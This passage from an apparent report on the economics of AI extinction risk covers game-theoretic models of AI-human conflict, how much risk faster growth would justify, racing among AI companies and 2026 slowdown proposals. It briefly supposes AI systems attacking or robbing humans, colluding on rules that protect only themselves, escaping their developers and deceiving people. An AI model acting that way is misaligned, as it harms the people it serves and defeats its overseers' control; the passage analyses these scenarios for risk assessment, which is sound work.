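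Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack is better off attacking too. People would also have to convince the AI that they would respect its rights even when doing so was inconvenient. And the benefit depends on people having something worth buying. If an AI became so productive that trading with people added almost nothing, the value of peace would fall back towards 3 and attacking would again be the better choice.

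Property rights could also make the third premise more likely to hold, because an AI that owned property could gain control of resources legally. Gans concludes nearly the opposite, that control of resources is the key to limiting harm, and notes that this fits proposals to forbid AI systems from owning property. Salib and Goldstein's proposal seems most useful for AI systems of roughly human ability, which would have much to gain from trade and could not be sure of winning a fight.

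### Cowen's and Hanson's doubts

Cowen objects to the whole method of reasoning. He argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology this important, just as nobody in the fifteenth century could have foreseen those of the printing press. He therefore gives little weight to a long argument for one particular outcome, such as extinction. The table of probabilities gives some support to this view, since economists had to invent every number in it. Cowen has also challenged those who expect extinction to bet on it.

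The usual reply is that ignorance is no reason to assume safety. Someone with no idea how likely any of the steps are might put each at 50 percent and arrive at a 19 percent chance of extinction, which is alarmingly high. But that figure depends on how the argument is divided into steps. If extinction required ten separate steps at 50 percent each, the result would be 0.1 percent. Cowen is right that such estimates are weak evidence, but that applies to very low estimates too.

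Hanson doubts that AI takeoff will be sudden, so he expects many AI systems that improve gradually and compete with one another. People would see failures while they were still small and could correct them. He has also argued since 2009 that it matters more whether future machines obey the law than whether they share human values. People who retire to a foreign country do not need their neighbours to share their values, as long as the law protects their savings. AI systems would need property and contracts to deal with each other, and robbing humans would put those institutions at risk.

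This is probably the best economic argument against extinction, because it does not require people to remain useful or AI to be kind. But European settlers in North America took land from its inhabitants while enforcing property law among themselves, and their legal system survived. AI systems might similarly agree on rules that protect only each other.

Hanson's argument also depends on power staying widely spread, so that no AI can safely ignore the others. Growiec and Prettner expect power to concentrate, because developers can copy the best AI onto all the available hardware and small differences in ability would compound. Rivals a few months behind the leader could still restrain it if progress stays near its present pace, but probably not if the gap is 243-fold after six months.

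## How much extinction risk would faster growth be worth?

None of the safeguards in the last section would remove the risk of extinction completely. But if AI made people much richer, some risk might be worth taking, just as people accept a small risk of dying when they drive to a better-paid job. The amount of risk worth taking depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI would help them live longer.

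### Ten times as much consumption, or extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts from what people already pay for safety. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*, and estimates for the United States are typically around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, that is about $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

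The other ingredient is a *utility function*, which measures how good a year of life is at each level of consumption. If today's consumption c is 1 and being dead has a value of zero, two standard functions that fit the figure of six are

logarithmic utility: u = 6 + ln c
risk aversion of 2: u = 7 − 1/c.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility never exceeds 7.

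Now suppose that AI offers a single gamble. Everyone dies with probability p, and otherwise everyone consumes ten times as much. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × u(10) is greater than u(1), so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − u(1)/u(10). With logarithmic utility this is 2.30/8.30, or about 28 percent. With a risk aversion of 2 it is 0.9/6.9, or about 13 percent. Other gains give the following limits:

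| Survivors' consumption | Largest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Largest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 7.7% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14.2% |
| Infinite | any risk below 100% | 14.3% (one in seven) |

The two utility functions give nearly the same answer for a doubling of consumption but very different answers for an economic singularity. With a risk aversion of 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the greatest utility that consumption could give them, so no amount of growth could justify an extinction risk above one-seventh. Jones finds the logarithmic result for infinite consumption unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses a risk aversion above one.

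### Running AI for longer, and living longer

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, so the risk from one more year of AI is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten.

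With logarithmic utility, this happens only after consumption has risen 55-fold, so society would run the AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, it would stop after four and a half years, when consumption had risen by 57 percent and the total risk had reached 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, society should not run the AI at all under either utility function. The trade would break even if life were worth five years of consumption, and life is already worth more than that.

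The second model adds ordinary progress. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI there is a single chance of extinction at the start, followed by either 10 percent growth or infinite consumption. AI might also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The largest acceptable risks are:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
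|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the highest extinction risk worth accepting is now 7.1 percent, half the one-in-seven limit in the simple gamble. The limit is lower because people who turn the gamble down still get richer at 2 percent a year and therefore give up less by refusing.

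Longer lives matter far more than extra consumption once risk aversion reaches 2. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change how long people can expect to live, and an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. In the model, a 1 percent death rate and a 1 percent discount rate together reduce the weight on the future by 2 percent a year. Halving the death rate cuts this to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of benefits worth a third more and would by itself justify a 25 percent risk of extinction.

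The 25 percent figure depends on the assumption that, without advanced AI, people would die at today's rate forever. If medicine would eventually halve the death rate without advanced AI, AI would only bring the improvement forward, and the acceptable risk would be lower. The figure also depends on the same AI providing both faster growth and longer lives. If a safer, narrower system could find the cures, longer lives would not be a reason to risk building superintelligence.

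### What to spend on safety

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes it for granted that companies will develop AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. Jones compares the problem with Covid-19. Americans responded to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent by limiting their economic activity so much that output fell by nearly 4 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. Jones does not suggest that 4 percent was the right amount, and the pandemic was short, whereas spending on AI safety might have to continue for many years.

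The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States (about $85,000). Over 20 years, this would come to between 5 and 6 percent of output a year. But it is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk, and spending might remove only part of it. The formula for the best share of output to spend, s, takes account of this:

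s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value. If the risk is 1 percent and remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

The full model gives much higher shares. In its central case, half of the 1 percent risk is removable, and spending one year's output would remove half of that removable risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years. Over 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the best share averages 8.1 percent. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly those where the risk is small and hard to reduce.

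These shares seem too high even for Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs 1.58 years of output and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Yet by Jones's estimate, removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of output. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the draft of March 2025. The model's period lasts ten years, but the $10 million value of remaining life is entered as 180 times a decade's consumption when it is 180 times a year's. With the units corrected, the best spending in the central case is zero. The 1.8 percent also falls to 0.18 percent if the spending has to last ten years.

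Spending heavily to reduce the risk would still make sense if the risk were higher. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the best amount to spend in the corrected model is about 8 percent of output a year.

The case for *some* extra spending doesn't depend on Jones's model. An extra 0.1 percent of US output costs about $85 per person, so at $10 million per life, it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 120,000. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. When spending is that low, the first extra billion dollars might achieve far more than an average billion in the model. But nobody has measured this effect, and the money could achieve almost nothing if safety researchers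 don't know what to try.

### Why Growiec and Prettner accept almost no risk

In Jones's models, the risk of extinction either comes all at once when AI arrives or stays constant from year to year. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that takes over peacefully and causes extinction later. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between growth of 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover and 30 percent with one. In their main case, risk aversion is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year.

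| What follows an AI takeover | When the planner would accept it |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a later date | Only if extinction is at least 196 years away |
| A single chance of immediate extinction | Only if the chance is below 0.28% |
| A 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, and a further chance of extinction after 50 years | Only if the later chance is below 1.2% |
| A yearly risk that keeps rising as consumption grows | Never |

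The limit on the risk of immediate extinction rises from 0.28 percent to 45 percent with logarithmic utility, but falls to about 0.001 percent with a risk aversion of 2. Jones's limit for that level of risk aversion is thousands of times higher.

Most of that difference comes from how much people value being alive in each model. Jones chose the utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption and start from today's level. Their results imply that today's level is about 47,000 times the minimum, which would make sense if they measured consumption in dollars and set the minimum at one dollar a year. From there, with a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, so people would rarely accept even a risk as small as crossing a road to earn money.

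If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and everything else stays the same, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. The 0.28 percent limit is therefore weak evidence that society should reject small risks. The scenarios are still useful for showing that a risk that grows with the economy is much worse than a single gamble, because the danger continues after the first few decades.

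Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with logarithmic utility, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year forever to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30 percent a year, that would leave their consumption only about seven years behind where it would otherwise be. The sacrifice would also begin after the takeover, when growth had already accelerated. It therefore measures how bad extinction would be compared with a very rich future, but is a poor guide to how much a government could usefully spend on safety research today. Growiec and Prettner nonetheless conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal".

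### Could faster growth lower the total risk?

The calculations so far assume that people who refuse the gamble are safe. Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner dispute this because nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would remain dangerous even if the economy stopped growing. If the chance of extinction stayed at 0.1 percent a year forever, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving another thousand years and no chance of surviving indefinitely.

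*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines how growth affects the chance that a catastrophe *ever* happens. Suppose civilisation must pass through a dangerous stage of technology, with a 0.5 percent risk each year, before it reaches a safe one. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 39 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 22 percent. Faster progress may raise next year's risk by bringing dangerous inventions forward, but it lowers the total risk by shortening the dangerous stage. If no safe stage exists, extinction is eventually certain at either speed.

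Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an economic reason to expect a safe stage. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and their lives are worth more to them, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk could then rise at first and later fall, as some pollution has done in countries that became rich. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high".

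Growiec and Prettner point out that in this model humanity survives only if the share of potential consumption it gives up for safety eventually approaches 100 percent. The remaining consumption could still be large in a rich enough economy, but governments would have to keep choosing safety over consumption forever. A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear does not fade as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy can reverse their result.

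The result applies only when *all* technology accelerates at once, which is a bigger difficulty for self-improving AI. If dangerous technologies speed up while protective ones advance at their old pace, total risk can rise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this lowers the chance of long-run survival to zero. Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities first, and perhaps safety research much later.

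The danger may also come from building a superintelligence rather than from living with a given level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this *transition risk*. If building one carries a 10 percent chance of extinction at any speed, faster progress only brings that risk sooner. If rushing raises the chance to 15 percent, faster progress is safer overall only if it lowers the other risks to humanity by more than it adds. Their argument therefore gives good reason not to treat stagnation as safe, but much weaker reason to speed up AI in particular.

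### People alive today and people not yet born

Most people alive today will die within the next century whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", rather than to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose someone has 40 years left, and a superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If that person cares only about expected lifespan, building it is worthwhile at any extinction risk below 97 percent.

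This simple calculation gives the thousandth extra year the same value as the first. Bostrom also considers models in which later years count for less and in which safety improves over time, and still finds that high risks are often worth accepting. If 1 percent of people die each year and a superintelligence would have saved them, a year's delay helps the people alive today only if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about one percentage point. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The abstract, as reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan makes sense if researchers learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study.

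The conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future people. Bostrom says so in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he warns that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. Even people who care only about the present generation may want their grandchildren to exist, and a count of expected years of life leaves that out.

Counting future generations usually lowers the acceptable risk, because extinction would also prevent their lives. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a lower discount rate cuts the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent. At the lower rate, the combined yearly discount for impatience and death, net of births, is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the future with AI is worth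 about 11 times as much.

That result comes partly from the way the model counts people. If the birth rate stays the same, a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, so most of the gain goes to extra people. Jones shows that the basic effect doesn't depend on endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and someone who cares equally about every year of life would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction. A person who thinks that adding people to the world has no value in itself could reject both numbers.

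Discounting can produce equally strange results. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, a 0.28 percent chance of extinction now is about as bad as certain extinction in 196 years, because at a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after that point makes up just 0.28 percent of the value of the whole future. A government that used this rate for questions of survival would care very little whether anyone was alive in 2300. At a rate of 0.2 percent, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it was more than 3,500 years away.

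At the opposite extreme, a zero discount rate would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today to make extinction slightly less likely, if the future could last for millions of years. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on this reasoning because it demands too much of the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts mainly the lives of existing citizens, already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

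The future may also be worth less than its possible length suggests. *Summary: High risk, low reward* (Harris, 2023) describes a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad makes this argument. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in this and every later century, it can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing this century's risk would add only one century, because the later risks remain. Someone who believes both that the risk is high and that preventing extinction has astronomical value must therefore believe that the risk will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad argues that this belief lacks a strong defence, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote their model partly in reply.

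### Who takes the gamble?

All of these models assume that a single planner makes the decision, but people would reasonably disagree about the same gamble. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to an American with average consumption, 2.5 to someone with half as much, and 13 to someone with twice as much. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, the poorest person should want to use it and the other two should not. If the risk is 1 percent, only the richest should object. No one can opt out of a risk of extinction, so either decision would go against some people's preferences.

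In practice, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide how much risk to take. They think these people are unusually willing to take existential risks, and that competition may push them to take more. Such a person might also receive far more than an average share of the gains, while bearing the same risk of death as everyone else. The largest risk a planner would accept on everyone's behalf therefore can't be used to predict the risk a company will take.

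Extinction may also be worse than the sum of individual deaths. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, because nobody would be left to recover. Jones acknowledges that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

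The value of a statistical life has a related weakness, because it comes from small risks, such as 1 in 10,000, where the payment is a small part of someone's income. At the same rate, avoiding a 13 percent chance of death would be worth $1.3 million, which most people could never pay. Extending the figure to such large risks requires a utility function. Economists have to estimate that function from choices about ordinary amounts of money, and nobody has observed how people value consumption at a hundred times today's average.

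Jones calls the yearly extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, it is best to run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 percent and never to switch it on if the risk is 2 percent. Better economic data could narrow the range for risk aversion, since most estimates from people's behaviour are above one. Estimating the extinction risk would require evidence about how particular AI systems behave and whether people can control them.

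## Why do companies race, and what would a delay achieve?

Many people who run AI companies say that the systems they are building could kill everyone, including themselves. Economists can explain part of why they build them anyway. A company that takes such a risk keeps the profit from being first but bears only a tiny part of the possible harm. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an *external cost*, and pollution is the standard example.

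Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation Anthropic was seeking in November 2026, considers a project with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. Its shareholders' expected loss is 1 percent of $1.4 trillion, or $14 billion, so as investors they benefit if the project is worth more than that. If each life is valued at $10 million, avoiding the risk would be worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States alone. The shareholders' expected loss is about 0.04 percent of that.

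Governments usually tax external costs or let victims sue. Neither works for extinction, because no company could pay a $34 trillion tax and no victims would be left to sue. Liability can still discourage smaller accidents. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting both safety regulation and liability, since neither is enough alone.

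### Two companies and a shared risk

Suppose that two companies compete for profits of $1 trillion. They split the profits equally if both wait for better safety methods or if both go ahead. If only one goes ahead, it gets $800 billion and the other gets $200 billion. Each company that goes ahead adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which each company counts as a loss of $2 trillion to itself. After subtracting the expected loss, one company's payoffs in billions of dollars are:

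| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 500 | 0 |
| Company goes ahead | 600 | 100 |

The company is $100 billion better off going ahead than waiting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go ahead and get $100 billion each, though they would get $500 billion each if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry that way in July.

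Now suppose that one company going ahead is nearly as dangerous as two, so the chance of disaster is 19 percent with one and 20 percent with both:

| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 500 | −180 |
| Company goes ahead | 420 | 100 |

Waiting alone is now a worse choice, because the company gives up $300 billion in profit to lower the risk by one percentage point. But an agreement is easier to keep, because a company that goes ahead while its rival waits creates the whole 19 percent risk by itself, so it does better to wait too. In this case, inspectors who could confirm that the rival had stopped might be enough, whereas in the first case the companies would also need penalties for cheating.

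An agreement between two companies to wait breaks down if a third refuses to stop. If the third company creates an 18 percent risk on its own and each of the other two adds one percentage point, those two get only 140 each by waiting together, but either could get 420 by breaking the agreement.

Anthropic has reasoned similarly. In February 2026 it dropped a promise never to train a system without first guaranteeing that its safety measures were adequate. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors continued. In June the company supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. The argument is reasonable, but every company in a race can use it, including the leader.

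### How rivalry and information affect safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival building a safe AI is as bad for a team as a disaster.

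If the teams know each other's abilities, the leader chooses

safety = lead over the second team / e,

up to a maximum of 1. If it chose any more, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent if e is 1 and 60 percent if e is 0.5. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can afford to be completely safe. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the typical lead.

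Information also raises the danger in *Racing to the precipice*. Suppose that two teams have random abilities between 0 and 1, and that e is 1. If neither team knows either team's ability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If they know both abilities, the winner's safety equals its lead, which averages one-third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. A team that knows the race is close can make sure of winning by cutting safety a little, while the same cut only slightly improves the chances of a team that doesn't know where it stands.

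This is a problem for proposals that AI companies publish more about their progress. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote in November about sharing each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Sharing it would show rivals how close the race was. But the economic model doesn't include a regulator who could use the information to enforce a limit, so it better supports giving the figures to inspectors in confidence than withholding them entirely.

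### When slower adoption is best

The race models explain why companies might go too fast, but not how fast they should go. Daron Acemoglu and the economist Todd Lensman studied that question in their 2023 paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many industries but might prove disastrous, and industries that already depend on it may be unable to give it up. Society learns more about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as evidence of its safety builds up. Companies adopt it too quickly because they ignore part of the damage it could cause.

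If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. If it proved unsafe after the economy could no longer stop using it, it would do more harm than a slower-improving one, so it is worth waiting longer to find out whether it is safe.

The value of waiting comes from what people learn. Suppose a technology brings in $1 billion a year but has a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of $50 billion, and a year of tests would show whether it is dangerous. Waiting costs $1 billion and avoids an expected loss of $5 billion. If the tests were uninformative, waiting would still cost $1 billion but would not avoid the expected loss.

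Acemoglu and Lensman's result applies less well to extinction risk. Their policy controls how widely industries *use* a technology, but a misaligned AI could escape from the company that trained it before any industry adopted it. A few safe years are also weaker evidence of safety for AI than for a technology that stays the same, since the next model may be able to do things the last one could not.

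### The calls for a slowdown

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that quotes the text, points out that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask for the slowdown itself.

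In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). The same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Altman agreed that AI should advance more slowly than it could, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

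*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the general pace of progress. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could also block the training or release of models that were too dangerous. On the same day, Altman and Brockman instead proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and raising that limit as safety methods improved.

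On its own, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.) Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

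### How much time would these measures buy?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group that forecasts AI progress, put the measures into its own model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
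| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model, from January 2027 | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. A six-week delay sets the company back by only a few days because its other research continues. Its researchers can keep finding better algorithms, so the delayed model should be better than it would have been in November.

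A waiting period has a limited effect for a similar reason. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. They find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent evidence.

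A wait would matter more if the loop became very fast, because it would set a minimum time for each cycle, like the one Ord describes. In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, efficiency first doubles in six months. If every doubling required a new model, a 60-day wait would end the acceleration after efficiency had risen about 250-fold, while a 14-day wait would have no effect until it had risen nearly 400,000-fold. Amodei's stated aim for the 14 days is modest, to prevent "the tightest version of the RSI loop".

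None of this comes close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that dangerous AI is six model generations away, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now compares Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85.

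Lifland thinks even a one- or two-year slowdown would be too short. He expects safe superintelligence to require a slowdown of many years, much longer than the US lead over China, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Does a careful company make the race safer?

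Amodei defends taking part in the race by arguing that a successful, careful company starts a "race to the top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice. Anthropic also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI then did the same. But Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

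The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, thinks Anthropic does more harm than good. On 18 November it publicised a statement whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of the AI company xAI. They call for rejecting Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance". In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while presenting self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement and push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

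Both sides could be right about the effects they describe. Suppose the risk would be 10 percent without Anthropic. If its example leads rivals to cut the risk by a fifth, to 8 percent, but the faster race raises it by a quarter, the risk is 10 percent again. Nobody has measured either effect. Mowshowitz adds that a race to the top achieves little if even the most careful company is not careful enough. The model by Armstrong and colleagues can't show which effect is larger, because all its teams care equally about safety.

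### The case against slowing down

Delaying AI would postpone its benefits. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly for this reason. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A slowdown could also help less careful competitors. President Trump has warned that tighter rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. Suppose a company has a 70 percent chance of building superintelligence before its rival, and the risk of extinction is 5 percent if the company wins and 10 percent if the rival does. The total risk is 6.5 percent. A delay that cuts the company's own risk to 4 percent but gives the rival an even chance of winning raises the total to 7 percent. The delay lowers the total risk only if the rival's chance of winning stays below about 42 percent. Amodei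 therefore wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while seeking an agreement with China. If China refused a deal, Lifland would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of complying, while companies with many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half for one with $100 million. A law could exempt small developers, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download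 and change.

Noah (2026) shares the Trump advisers' suspicion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. An agreement to slow down could raise their profits even if it did nothing for safety, because each could spend less on chips without falling behind the other. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

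The evidence about Anthropic's motives is mixed. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite. But the Future of Life Institute says experts criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic for weakening state efforts.

Sacks has also argued that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). This is true, and Anthropic's delay is an example. But in both payoff tables, a company that waits alone gets the worst result, so voluntary delays will probably stay short.

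### What a delay has to achieve

The methods for valuing lower risk in the last section give a rough test. Consider a person with 40 years left to live. Suppose that AI would raise the growth of consumption from 2 to 10 percent a year and cut the yearly risk of death from 1 to 0.5 percent. A one-year delay postpones these benefits by a year, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least this many percentage points:

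| Benefit postponed by a year | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Lower risk of death | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Counting future generations would usually lower these thresholds, but they still explain much of the disagreement. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.5 percent should reject a one-year delay even if it eliminated the risk, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should accept a two-year delay that cuts it to below about 7 percent. The large reduction Amodei hopes for would easily meet that second test.

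A shorter delay doesn't have to reduce risk as much to be worthwhile. If Anthropic's six-week delay postpones the benefits of AI by only two or three days, it needs to lower the risk by about 1 in 10,000 with logarithmic utility, and by less with a risk aversion of 2. The AI Futures Project's estimate therefore suggests that the delay would have little effect but would also sacrifice little. Better protection against theft might justify it even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

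The effect of a longer delay depends on what researchers do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. Today's models can, so a month of studying them should teach researchers more. But if a company spends that month mainly finding better algorithms, it may have a more dangerous model to control when the delay ends.

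## Do interest rates and share prices reveal what markets expect?

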